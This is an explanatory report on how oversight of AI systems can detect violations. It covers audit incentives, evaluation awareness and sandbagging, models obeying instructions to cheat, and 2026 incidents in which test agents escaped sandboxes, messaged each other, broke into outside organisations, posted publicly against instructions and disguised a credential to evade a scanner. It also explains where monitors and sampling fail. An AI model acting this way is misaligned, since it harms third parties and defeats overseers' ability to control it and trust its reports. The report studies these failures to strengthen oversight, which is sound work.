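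Most of the improvement seems to come from declining to answer. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the trained solver to attempt every problem, it failed 58% of the held-out problems and 85% of those in LiveCodeBench. The original model had answered 62% and 85% incorrectly, although the two sets of figures are not exactly comparable. The trained solver mostly declined problems it would have got wrong, failing 86% and 99% of them when forced to answer.

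Knowing when to decline is useful, but on LiveCodeBench the solver struck the wrong balance between answering and declining. It solved fewer problems overall than the solver trained with simple fixed rewards, and the pair scored below the original model on the overseer's scale. A system can also give fewer wrong answers and still be useless. Another solver, trained alone with a small reward for declining, cut wrong answers to 1% of its responses by declining 97.5% of the held-out problems.

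Each result comes from a single training run, and it is unclear how much the choice of rewards contributed. Over 80 rounds, the program used each of the eight sets 8 to 11 times and rated them almost equally at the end, so it came close to simple rotation. A run that switched sets at random would show whether choosing helped.

In one of the runs with fixed rewards, the auditor declined to write a test 99.7% of the time after 46 rounds. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the paradox, arguing that the auditor had too little reason to check once correct answers became common. But about 60% of responses to the held-out problems were still wrong at the end of that run, which left many errors to catch. The auditor earned 1 point for a catch but lost 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test, so an auditor that wrote poor tests may have scored better by declining. The main comparisons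 also never changed the solver's penalty alone, so they do not test the paradox directly.

To keep the auditor working, Agarwal and colleagues propose that a human or another outside judge review every answer the auditor flags and a hidden random share of those it passes. The auditor would lose points for errors found among the passed answers. Engineering colleges in Gujarat similarly repeated 20% of the auditors' readings. If the judge reviews 5% of passed answers, each reviewed answer represents 20 passed answers in the overseer's estimate of the overall error rate, so the estimate will be noisy.

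### Telling a model how someone will check it

A trained model can respond to the chance of a check only if it has some information about that chance. Interest in such responses grew partly because models sometimes break rules without being told to. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn showed in 2023 that language models acting as agents may engage in insider trading while pursuing profit, as Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) note in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. This raises the question of whether warning models about reviews would prevent such behaviour.

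In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a related question with five models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. Each model answered questions and rated from 0 to 1 how much each part of the input had influenced its answer. A verifier can test a rating by replacing that part several times and counting how often the answer changes, but it has the resources to test only some parts.

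Suppose changing one part alters the answer half the time, so the honest report is 0.5. The verifier checks a part by trying three replacements, and the penalty is the squared difference between the report and the share of replacements that alter the answer. With three replacements that share can't be exactly 0.5, so if the verifier checks the part, the model loses 0.083 points on average for an honest report and 0.333 for a report of 0. Honesty is therefore better if the verifier chooses parts at random. If it checks only the parts that the model reports as important, the model can avoid the check by reporting 0 and lose nothing.

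Zhang and colleagues worked out what a perfectly calculating reporter would do. When the verifier used the reports to decide which parts to check, the reporter set 37% of the parts to zero. When the verifier reserved a tenth of its checks for parts chosen regardless of the report, about 98% of reports were honest. An overseer who concentrates on incidents that operators describe as serious could likewise reserve some checks for incidents chosen regardless of how operators describe them.

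The language models chose from a menu of reports. When each option came with its expected score, they almost always picked the all-zero report under the first rule and the honest one when checks did not depend on the reports. When they had only a description of the rule, their choices followed the incentives much less closely. The result without scores is probably more relevant to deployed systems, since instructions rarely list the expected payoff of each violation. Picking the highest number from a list also shows little about whether a model can reason about being caught.

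Zhang and colleagues varied how the verifier chose what to check but kept the number of checks the same. To match the call-centre experiment more closely, researchers could tell the same model that someone will review 0%, 1%, 10% or 50% of its work, keep everything else constant and count violations. If violations fell between 0% and 1% but not at higher rates, the mention of a review would probably matter more than the odds. A model might treat that mention as a sign that the rule is important, without weighing any risk. A steady fall from 1% to 50% would be better evidence that the model takes the odds into account, though training on human writing about audits could produce the same pattern without deliberate calculation.

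### When a model recognises a test

The stated odds are the general likelihood of a check. A particular task may also contain signs that it is a test, such as an invented company or an oddly convenient chance to break a rule. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it rather than using it. If this recognition changes the model's behaviour, the test does not measure how the model behaves in ordinary use.

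Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and breaks no rules in those, but breaks a rule in 5% of the tests it mistakes for real work. The evaluator will find violations in 1% of all tests. If the model never mistakes real work for a test, it will break a rule in 5% of comparable real situations. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would make the 1% figure more precise but no closer to 5%. Similarly, more laboratory tests would not have exposed Volkswagen's software.

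Test recognition also distorts comparisons between models. If a newer model recognises 90% of tests and still breaks a rule in 5% of the rest, its measured rate falls to 0.5%. The developer could report that violations had halved when behaviour in ordinary use had not changed. The measured rate can also be too high, if a model treats a test as a game in which nobody can be hurt and breaks rules it would otherwise follow.

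The concern with tests of ability is sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work which found that language models can do this, so a low score on a test of dangerous skills is weaker evidence that the skills are absent.

Evaluators can look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behaviour. Comparing violations on the same task with and without signs of a test is more informative. A gap would show that the signs affect behaviour, but not whether the model reasoned about being caught or had merely learned during training to be more careful with text that looks like a test.

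Sampling logs of ordinary use avoids much of the problem, because reviewing them afterward gives the model no sign of a check before it acts. But detecting rare violations this way takes very large samples, whereas an evaluator can create a risky situation a thousand times in a day. An overseer could use tests to learn which violations are possible and logs to estimate how common they are.

Test results also depend on the background material the evaluator has. In automated audits, one model probes another and a judge scores the result. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) varied the material given to the auditing model. When GPT-5.6 audited Grok for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task), the average score was 1.7 without extra material, 1.6 with a real codebase and 6.1 with transcripts. When Grok audited another copy of Grok for compliance with harmful requests,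 the average fell from 6.5 without extra material to 3.8 with the codebase. Each average covers 20 audits, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the rise from 1.7 to 6.1 is too large to be noise. A developer that reported only the 1.7 would give a very different picture of Grok from one that reported the 6.1.

### People who delegate to AI

An AI system can also act dishonestly because of the person who instructs it. Köbis and colleagues ran 13 experiments on whether people behave less honestly when a machine acts for them. In most of these, participants saw the results of ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point reported. An honest report paid about 35 cents on average, while a report of ten sixes paid 60.

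In the first study, 597 people were randomly assigned to one of four ways of reporting. In the second, 801 people had similar options but could choose whether to delegate, and about half of those with the choice delegated. The shares of honest participants were almost the same in both studies.

| How participants reported | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported each roll themselves | 95% |
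| They told the machine what to report for each possible roll | 75% |
| They chose one of three example datasets to train the machine | 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

Participants' pay depended only on the reported numbers, so fear of fines does not explain the differences. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and that a dial or a dataset lets them profit without explicitly stating the lie. The second study's delegation figures cover only people who chose to delegate, and they may have been less honest to begin with. The first study assigned participants at random, which rules out this explanation for its results.

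The deterrence condition leaves out such unease. Suppose a shortcut is worth $100 to an employee, but she would pay $80 to avoid the discomfort of taking it herself. An expected penalty of $20 then deters her. If she can get the same result by giving an AI system a vague goal, and would pay only $20 to avoid the discomfort of doing that, the expected penalty has to be $80 to deter her. With the same fine and recognition rate, the overseer would have to review four times as many cases.

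People did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human and for a machine, and about a quarter of the instructions requested some cheating. In a fourth study, which used a tax task where the tax went to the Red Cross, participants wanted machines to declare 83% of their income, on average, and humans 85%.

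The human and AI agents differed much more in their responses. People obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although obeying earned them money. The four language models obeyed about 95% of such instructions in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. An employee who refuses a dishonest order acts as an informal check on her manager, and a company that gives her work to a model may lose that check.

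Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity helped less than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed directly after the participant's own instructions. However, someone has to foresee the violation to write such a specific ban. The study tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the rates may not hold for current systems. The stakes were also only a few cents.

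The results suggest that an overseer should check what an operator asks of its system as well as what the system does. A developer could read all of a retailer's settings and standing instructions, because there are far fewer of them than refunds. The developer would still need to test what the system does in pursuit of a goal, because an instruction to maximise profit may lead to cheating without mentioning it.

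## Records of log review and incidents at AI companies and operators

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. Both companies then published accounts of what they had been monitoring at the time, so readers can compare the checks with what the checks missed.

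### What the companies were reading

Language models that work on long tasks usually write out their reasoning before they act. OpenAI uses other programs to read this "chain of thought" and look for signs of cheating, data theft or attempts to get round a safeguard. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors covered many training runs of its most advanced models and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not the security tests in which the break-in happened.

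OpenAI chose what to monitor by risk, much as an auditor examines the largest invoices first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company focused its monitoring on internal use and training because these could combine its strongest models with access to sensitive systems. Security tests probably seemed less risky because they ran in sandboxes, isolated environments that OpenAI had designed to keep the models off the internet.

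Anthropic watched some of its high-risk tests as they ran. For the rest, software generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed three incidents involving six test runs by the time the blog ai.rud.is (2026) commented on its August 2026 Risk Report. The blog puts the sampling rate where those incidents occurred at 0.2%. A random sample at that rate has about a 1.2% chance of including any of the six runs, and the rate would have to be about 39% for a 95% chance.

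The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal testing switched off the blocking of dangerous biological requests in the system contractors used to give Anthropic feedback on its models. The setting affected about 50,000 people from May 2025 to April 2026. It also switched off the labels that would have sent suspicious conversations to a human reviewer. Anthropic later had a model scan the stored conversations, and people read 62 that it had flagged as high-risk. They found none that gave an attacker usable help.

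According to the commentary on ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitoring also did not cover all use of AI agents inside the company, and employees could easily disable it. In one incident, which the blog discusses under a heading about an agent that deleted jobs, the employee's AI use was neither logged nor covered by automated monitoring. Anthropic left the details of some weaknesses out of the public version of its report. Publishing them could help someone evade the monitors, but omitting them makes it harder for outsiders to judge how serious the weaknesses are.

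A company can make up for a missed log review only if it still has the logs. In August, Anthropic found a break-in from January, so it must have kept the transcripts for about seven months. OpenAI traced the first file its AI agents left on an internal server to April 20, three months before it connected the agents to a break-in. Either company would have lost this evidence if it had deleted such records after 30 days.

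Outsiders know little about how businesses that build products on these models review their own logs. Stein and Dunlop noted in 2024 that some of these businesses scanned conversations to find and close the accounts of state-backed hackers, but that few companies voluntarily shared even samples of usage data. They also warned that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom. One proposal they mentioned would restrict usage monitoring to businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries, which would exempt most ordinary conversations.

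### Four discoveries in 2026

The table covers incidents for which the developers have given both the date of the act and the date of discovery, at least roughly.

| What happened | When | When the developer learned of it | How it came to light | What the developer was monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents in OpenAI training runs left each other messages and reached the internet | From May 12 | Late May, though leaders handling a July 5 alert did not know | A team at OpenAI noticed | Written reasoning in many training runs |
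| AI agents in OpenAI security tests broke into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | A security alert on July 19, then contact with Hugging Face | Security alerts, but not written reasoning |
| Claude models in security tests broke into three organisations' systems | From April | Late July | A search of old transcripts | Mostly a sample of transcripts, after the tests |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a security test | January | August | Anthropic was collecting transcripts for an outside review | Mostly a sample of transcripts, after the tests |

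The three break-ins took between about a week and seven months to discover. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

None of these cases arose while a customer was using a released product. Companies switch off some safeguards in security tests to find out the most a model can do, so the models had more freedom than they would in a product. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, its model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. The incidents therefore give little idea of how often customers' systems do such things. But they did real harm, partly to organisations that had not agreed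 to take part in any test.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had several opportunities to stop its AI agents before they reached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran in sandboxes and could fetch software from a shared internal server. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, one agent left a note on this server on May 12 asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and began to write their own. By May 26, some had used the server to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team saw instances of both the notes and the internet access.

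On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. The staff who investigated traced it to a security test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. The agents' activity crashed the server on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the routes it had identified and resumed its security tests on July 7. The agents were back on the internet the next day. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find solutions to their test.

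Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A new alert on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to a collection of stolen credentials, including some for Hugging Face. They warned Hugging Face on July 20 and learned that it had already replaced two of these Hugging Face credentials in response to the attack.

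The deterrence condition counts a violation as detected if someone looks at it and recognises it. In June, OpenAI's staff looked and recognised part of what was going on, but the test continued. The leaders responsible for the response in July did not know about the message board, which colleagues had seen weeks before. A company can act on a violation only if the person who recognises it can stop the work or tells someone who can. If reviewers recognise half of the violations they read but report only half of those to such a person, the effective recognition rate is 25%.

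OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if they had been running. That seems plausible, because the agents often described what they were doing in their written reasoning. But OpenAI made the estimate itself, after learning from its investigation what to look for. The June alert also came two weeks before the break-in but did not prevent it.

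At OpenAI's request, two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, wrote a 91-page analysis of the incident. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from July 7 to 13. That period includes the break-in but not the warnings in May and June, so outsiders have to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of why it missed those warnings.

### Anthropic's search of its old transcripts

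OpenAI's July 21 disclosure of its part in the attack prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that, in three incidents, Claude models had reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Two of the three organisations had not noticed, according to The State of AI.

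Anthropic's search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the January break-in. In a later assessment, Anthropic says it used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The agent missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed these tests in August while gathering material for METR, and found the break-in among them.

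Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out the 9.2 million (1.9%) that contained signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute per transcript, a person would have needed about 77 years of full-time work to do the same review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but four cases are too few to measure how much the search missed, because a search that misses a third of such incidents would still find all four about one time in five.

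Reviewers may also change their interpretation of a transcript after finding it. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After a closer analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. Mythos 5, for example, had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems had installed it. Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, but the model's actions changed little unless the evidence was unambiguous.

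Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents from the July announcement.

- New monitors that block dangerous actions during a test reliably caught this kind of behaviour.
- The security filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three.
- The filters that check autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two.
- New monitors that read the model's reasoning after the test would have caught two but missed Mythos 5.

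The last kind of monitor wrongly classed the actions as harmless because it relied on the model's written claim that the environment was simulated. It would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most even if it had read every transcript. A monitor that reads only the actions would not depend on the model's explanation for them, but it might raise more false alarms when the environment really is simulated.

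The seven test runs in the four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. A monitor that raises an alarm within an hour may leave time to prevent harm that a reviewer reading the transcript the next day could only report.

### Single actions and whole sessions

Close monitoring of limited use has found problems sooner. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work for very long periods. The company let a limited number of employees use it under monitoring. The model behaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed, so OpenAI paused access, added safeguards and later restored access.

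A release of information can be impossible to reverse even when it is discovered quickly. On one occasion the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them publicly on GitHub instead. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other researchers had already seen it and used the method in their own work.

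On another occasion, a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model, which then disguised the credential so that the scanner would not recognise it. Each step could look acceptable on its own, much as each of eleven small payments might fall below a $500 review threshold. OpenAI's new monitor therefore considers the whole session and can pause it for the user to check.

An overseer can sample individual steps or whole sessions. If a violation consists of ten steps in one session, a reviewer who reads a random 1% of steps has about a 10% chance of seeing one of them, but will almost never see enough to understand what happened. A reviewer who reads a random 1% of sessions has a 1% chance of seeing the violation, but then sees all of it. Sampling sessions is therefore better when single steps look harmless, but not when any one of them would reveal the violation.

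OpenAI tested the new monitor by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI does not give the number of replays or a catch rate. A system built around known failures should also do well when tested on them.

### What the companies changed

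Both companies paused part of their work while they extended their monitoring. The table compares their practices before July with those they announced in August.

| | Before the incidents | Announced in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training and tests in which models use tools | Monitors read the reasoning in many training runs but not in the security tests involved | Monitoring is required for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
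| OpenAI: other use of Astra models with tools | No general requirement | Monitoring is required |
| OpenAI: response to a severe alert | On-call staff could let a test continue | Staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |
| Anthropic: security tests | Mostly automated review of a sample afterwards | A program blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person |
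| Anthropic: employees' use of AI agents | After-the-fact monitoring of coding agents | After-the-fact monitoring of most other uses too |

OpenAI eventually aims to monitor every workload in which a model is connected to tools. In its new system, detectors that use little computing power examine the model's internal activity at every token. They pass suspicious cases to programs that use more computing power to read the reasoning and the sequence of actions. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. For a company that spends $10 million running its models, leaving them unmonitored would therefore save about $2 million.

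The new rule for severe alerts may matter as much as the extra coverage. It requires OpenAI's staff to have a reason for letting a test continue after a severe alert, whereas in June the test continued unless they had a reason to stop it. Frequent false alarms would disrupt testing, and staff might then start to dismiss alarms too easily.

Anthropic's models learn from training environments, which consist of tasks and scoring rules. Automated monitors flagged faulty environments, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, and those environments stayed in use. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. It now plans to tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag.

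Another risk of monitoring during training is that a model can learn to avoid whatever the monitor penalises. Anthropic says it modified the new program for its training environments so that the program would not reward evasion. This is less of a concern in tests, as long as nobody uses the results to train the model.

Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced security filters to check before each test that the sandbox is sealed, state which systems the model may touch, and monitor its reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously. It asked them to confirm that the task has a solution too, because models are more likely to stray when they cannot complete a task. The tester is the operator here, because it runs the system. All four break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner.

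These are the companies' own descriptions of measures that were only weeks old. Evidence that a monitor is running doesn't establish how much it catches, and neither company has published a detection rate for ordinary work under the new rules.

### Internal audit

A company can set up an internal audit team to examine its controls, including whether its monitoring works as described. The team reports directly to the board, so the managers it examines cannot easily suppress its findings. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe such teams as standard in listed companies, banks and public bodies. They found little evidence that existing reviews of leading AI developers went beyond specific technical questions to the developers' overall controls.

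Gomez and colleagues distinguish between audits of a model, the systems around it and the company's decisions. A model audit might test whether a filter blocks dangerous answers, a systems audit might check whether logs capture every use, and a decision audit might examine who can stop a release. They judge that model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities but cost the most and go out of date fastest, while controls such as logging change more slowly.

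The incidents suggest that the other two kinds deserve attention. No test of a model's abilities would have revealed that a setting had switched off the labels on contractor conversations. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not cover that system. An internal auditor usually starts by listing everything that might need an audit, and could have asked which systems on the list had produced no alerts for months. An auditor at OpenAI could have followed a few security alerts from the first report to the final decision and checked who had heard about them.

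Choosing how often to audit is difficult. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover about three releases at once. More frequent audits would stay relevant but take up the time of the people who build and test the models. Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing different controls at different frequencies.

Employees can see sensitive material with less risk of a leak than an outside firm can, but they depend on the company for their careers. A compromise is to employ a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists for particular reviews. This argument draws on experience in other industries, and there is no trial or comparison of AI developers with and without an internal audit team. An auditor who reports to the board has little effect if the board does not act.

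### Why late detection does not reveal the cause

The incidents show that serious violations could go unnoticed for months in records the developer held, but not that infrequent reviews caused the violations. Testing that would require comparing similar models or companies under different review rates, as the call-centre experiment did with employees. OpenAI and Anthropic each changed their monitoring, pauses, sandboxes and training at about the same time, so a later fall in incidents could not be attributed to monitoring alone.

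The models' behavior also has other possible explanations. OpenAI's security test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that none of its models had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. This suggests that the agents were stuck on tasks they could not complete, whether or not they expected anyone to read their logs. Anthropic found no sign that the models in its cases had tried to hide evidence or avoid oversight.

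Training that rewards cheating may be another cause, and an experiment supports this. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models could earn high scores by cheating. In simulations, the trained model was willing to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Before this training, the same model did not behave as badly. Poor review of training environments might therefore lead to violations later, even if the model has no information about how often anyone checks. Anthropic suspects that imperfect checks contributed to its own incidents but has not established this.

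Some observations suggest that models respond to signs of review. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company discarded three days of training to remove the habit. In follow-up questioning about its break-in, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Both findings concern what a model says to or about an observer, and neither shows that a model breaks more rules when reviews are rare.

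It is equally hard to tell whether the companies took a hidden risk or misjudged one. They saved money by not monitoring the tests, outsiders could not see this, and outsiders bore part of the harm. These facts match the conditions for moral hazard, but a company that sincerely believed its sandbox was secure would have made the same choice. Records of what managers knew about the gaps, and whether they had rejected proposals to close them, would help distinguish the two explanations.

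The public record also omits violations that nobody has found. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face partly because the victim had noticed the attack. Anthropic searched its transcripts because a competitor had disclosed an incident, and two of the three victims in Anthropic's case had noticed nothing. A developer that never searched would have a cleaner record than either company, so counts of disclosed incidents are a poor way to compare companies.

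The same bias makes discovery delays look shorter than they are for recent violations. A violation from September 2026 that takes seven months to discover will not appear in any list until April 2027, so a list compiled now contains only the recent cases that somebody found quickly.

A company can estimate how often it detects violations by planting simulated ones in its ordinary logs and counting how many its staff respond to. If it planted 100 and staff responded to 60, the estimated detection probability would be about 60%, reflecting both the monitoring software and the people who read its alerts. The estimate would apply only to violations like the planted ones. An outsider may think of other kinds. For example, a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring in February and March found several weaknesses that the company had not known about.

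## Audits and inspections of AI companies by outsiders

The METR employee could attack Anthropic's monitoring only because Anthropic agreed. A law can stop a company from refusing an outside check, but it may still let the company choose the auditor, or even decide whether the law applies.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to software that scores or ranks people for a job or a promotion. An employer may use the software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor divides the group's selection rate by the rate for the group selected most often. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the result for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer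 can publish a low result and keep using the software.

Employers or the software's sellers choose and pay the auditor, as factories did under the old system in Gujarat. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, but each day of use is a separate violation, so a year of violations could cost almost $550,000. If an audit costs $20,000, about a 4% chance of being caught would deter an employer from skipping it, provided the city imposed the maximum fine for every day.

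Detection is difficult because employers have much discretion over whether the law applies to them. The law covers software only when it substantially assists or replaces a person's judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override what people concluded. Few people outside the company can see how much weight recruiters give a score. An employer that considers the score one factor among several publishes nothing, so its website looks like that of an employer with no such software.

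Suppose an inspector visits the websites of 100 employers and finds audit summaries on five of them. If only those five employers use software that the law covers, all of them comply. If 50 do, 45 of them are breaking the law. Visiting another 1,000 websites would not tell her which is true, because websites alone would almost never show her that an employer is breaking the law. She would have to find out how recruiters reached their decisions at some of the 95 employers that published nothing. The city could help by requiring every large employer to state whether it uses scoring software and how. An inspector could then compare these statements with hiring records.

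### The EU's powers and the White House accord

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents from a developer. If the documents do not show whether the developer complies, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or choose independent experts to do so. The developer may have to provide access to the model, including its source code.

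The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If the company expected to pay the full amount when caught, even a 10% chance of detection would deter a shortcut worth up to €60 million.

President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September 2026. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but according to Reuters, the accord does not specify how the reviews should work.

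| | Who chooses the checker | What the checker may examine | Notice | Publication | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring-software law | The employer or the seller, who also pays | Selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity | The employer arranges the date, at least once a year | A summary | Up to $1,500 per violation, with each day counted separately |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission | Documents, the model and its source code | A request with reasons and a deadline | Article 92, on evaluations, requires none | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
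| White House accord | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | None, since the accord is voluntary |

Governments can leave some of the checking to private auditors. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States. Public bodies tended to do more of the work when the information was sensitive, checks were expensive, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, public bodies design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only oversees the auditors.

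For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that require access to a model's internal workings, and that private firms do most audits of management and security under public oversight. They estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the US might need hundreds of public employees for this. Their study describes who does the auditing and testing in each industry but does not measure which arrangement works best. An authority responsible for every step can still delegate much of the work to the company it oversees, as the US aviation regulator did when it let Boeing certify its own aircraft.

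### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down and proposed that outsiders work inside them to verify that they did. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged the same day to let outsiders in too. These outsiders, known as embedded evaluators, would have access close to an employee's but work for someone else.

Anthropic chose its first evaluator within a week. It announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test its models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic also acknowledged that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. The arrangement is not exclusive, so Anthropic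 can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had signed agreements with four organisations. The table combines that announcement with details from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a program scores a model's attempts at tasks.

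| Assessor | Subject | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and how well monitors catch it | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site from early December, with one public report |
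| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than auditing, because its main readers are the people whose models it examines. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares it to contract work and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but counting Goodfire as a fourth independent check would be a mistake.

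### Access to people and documents

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. It can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their full written reasoning. It can also read a selection of OpenAI's tests and many old transcripts. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

METR's assessment is also narrower than METR proposed. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes a footnote in which OpenAI admitted this. (Mother Jones' publisher is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.) METR thinks evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

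Outside assessors also have limited contact with staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team may speak only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, it has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

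These limits matter because some failures leave few traces in formal documents. For example, an assessor who saw only the test results would have had trouble discovering that OpenAI's leaders did not know about the agents' message board. Asking several employees what they had seen, or reading what they wrote to each other at the time, would have made that discovery much more likely.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, also considers access to people more important than access to documents. He argued to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors can get no more done with a million documents than with none. But he also worries that auditors who have a desk in the building and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise staff they have befriended. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls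 the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". One remedy is to rotate auditors regularly, but each new team would spend weeks learning how the company works. A six-week pilot may be too short for friendships to form, but it also leaves little time to learn about a large company.

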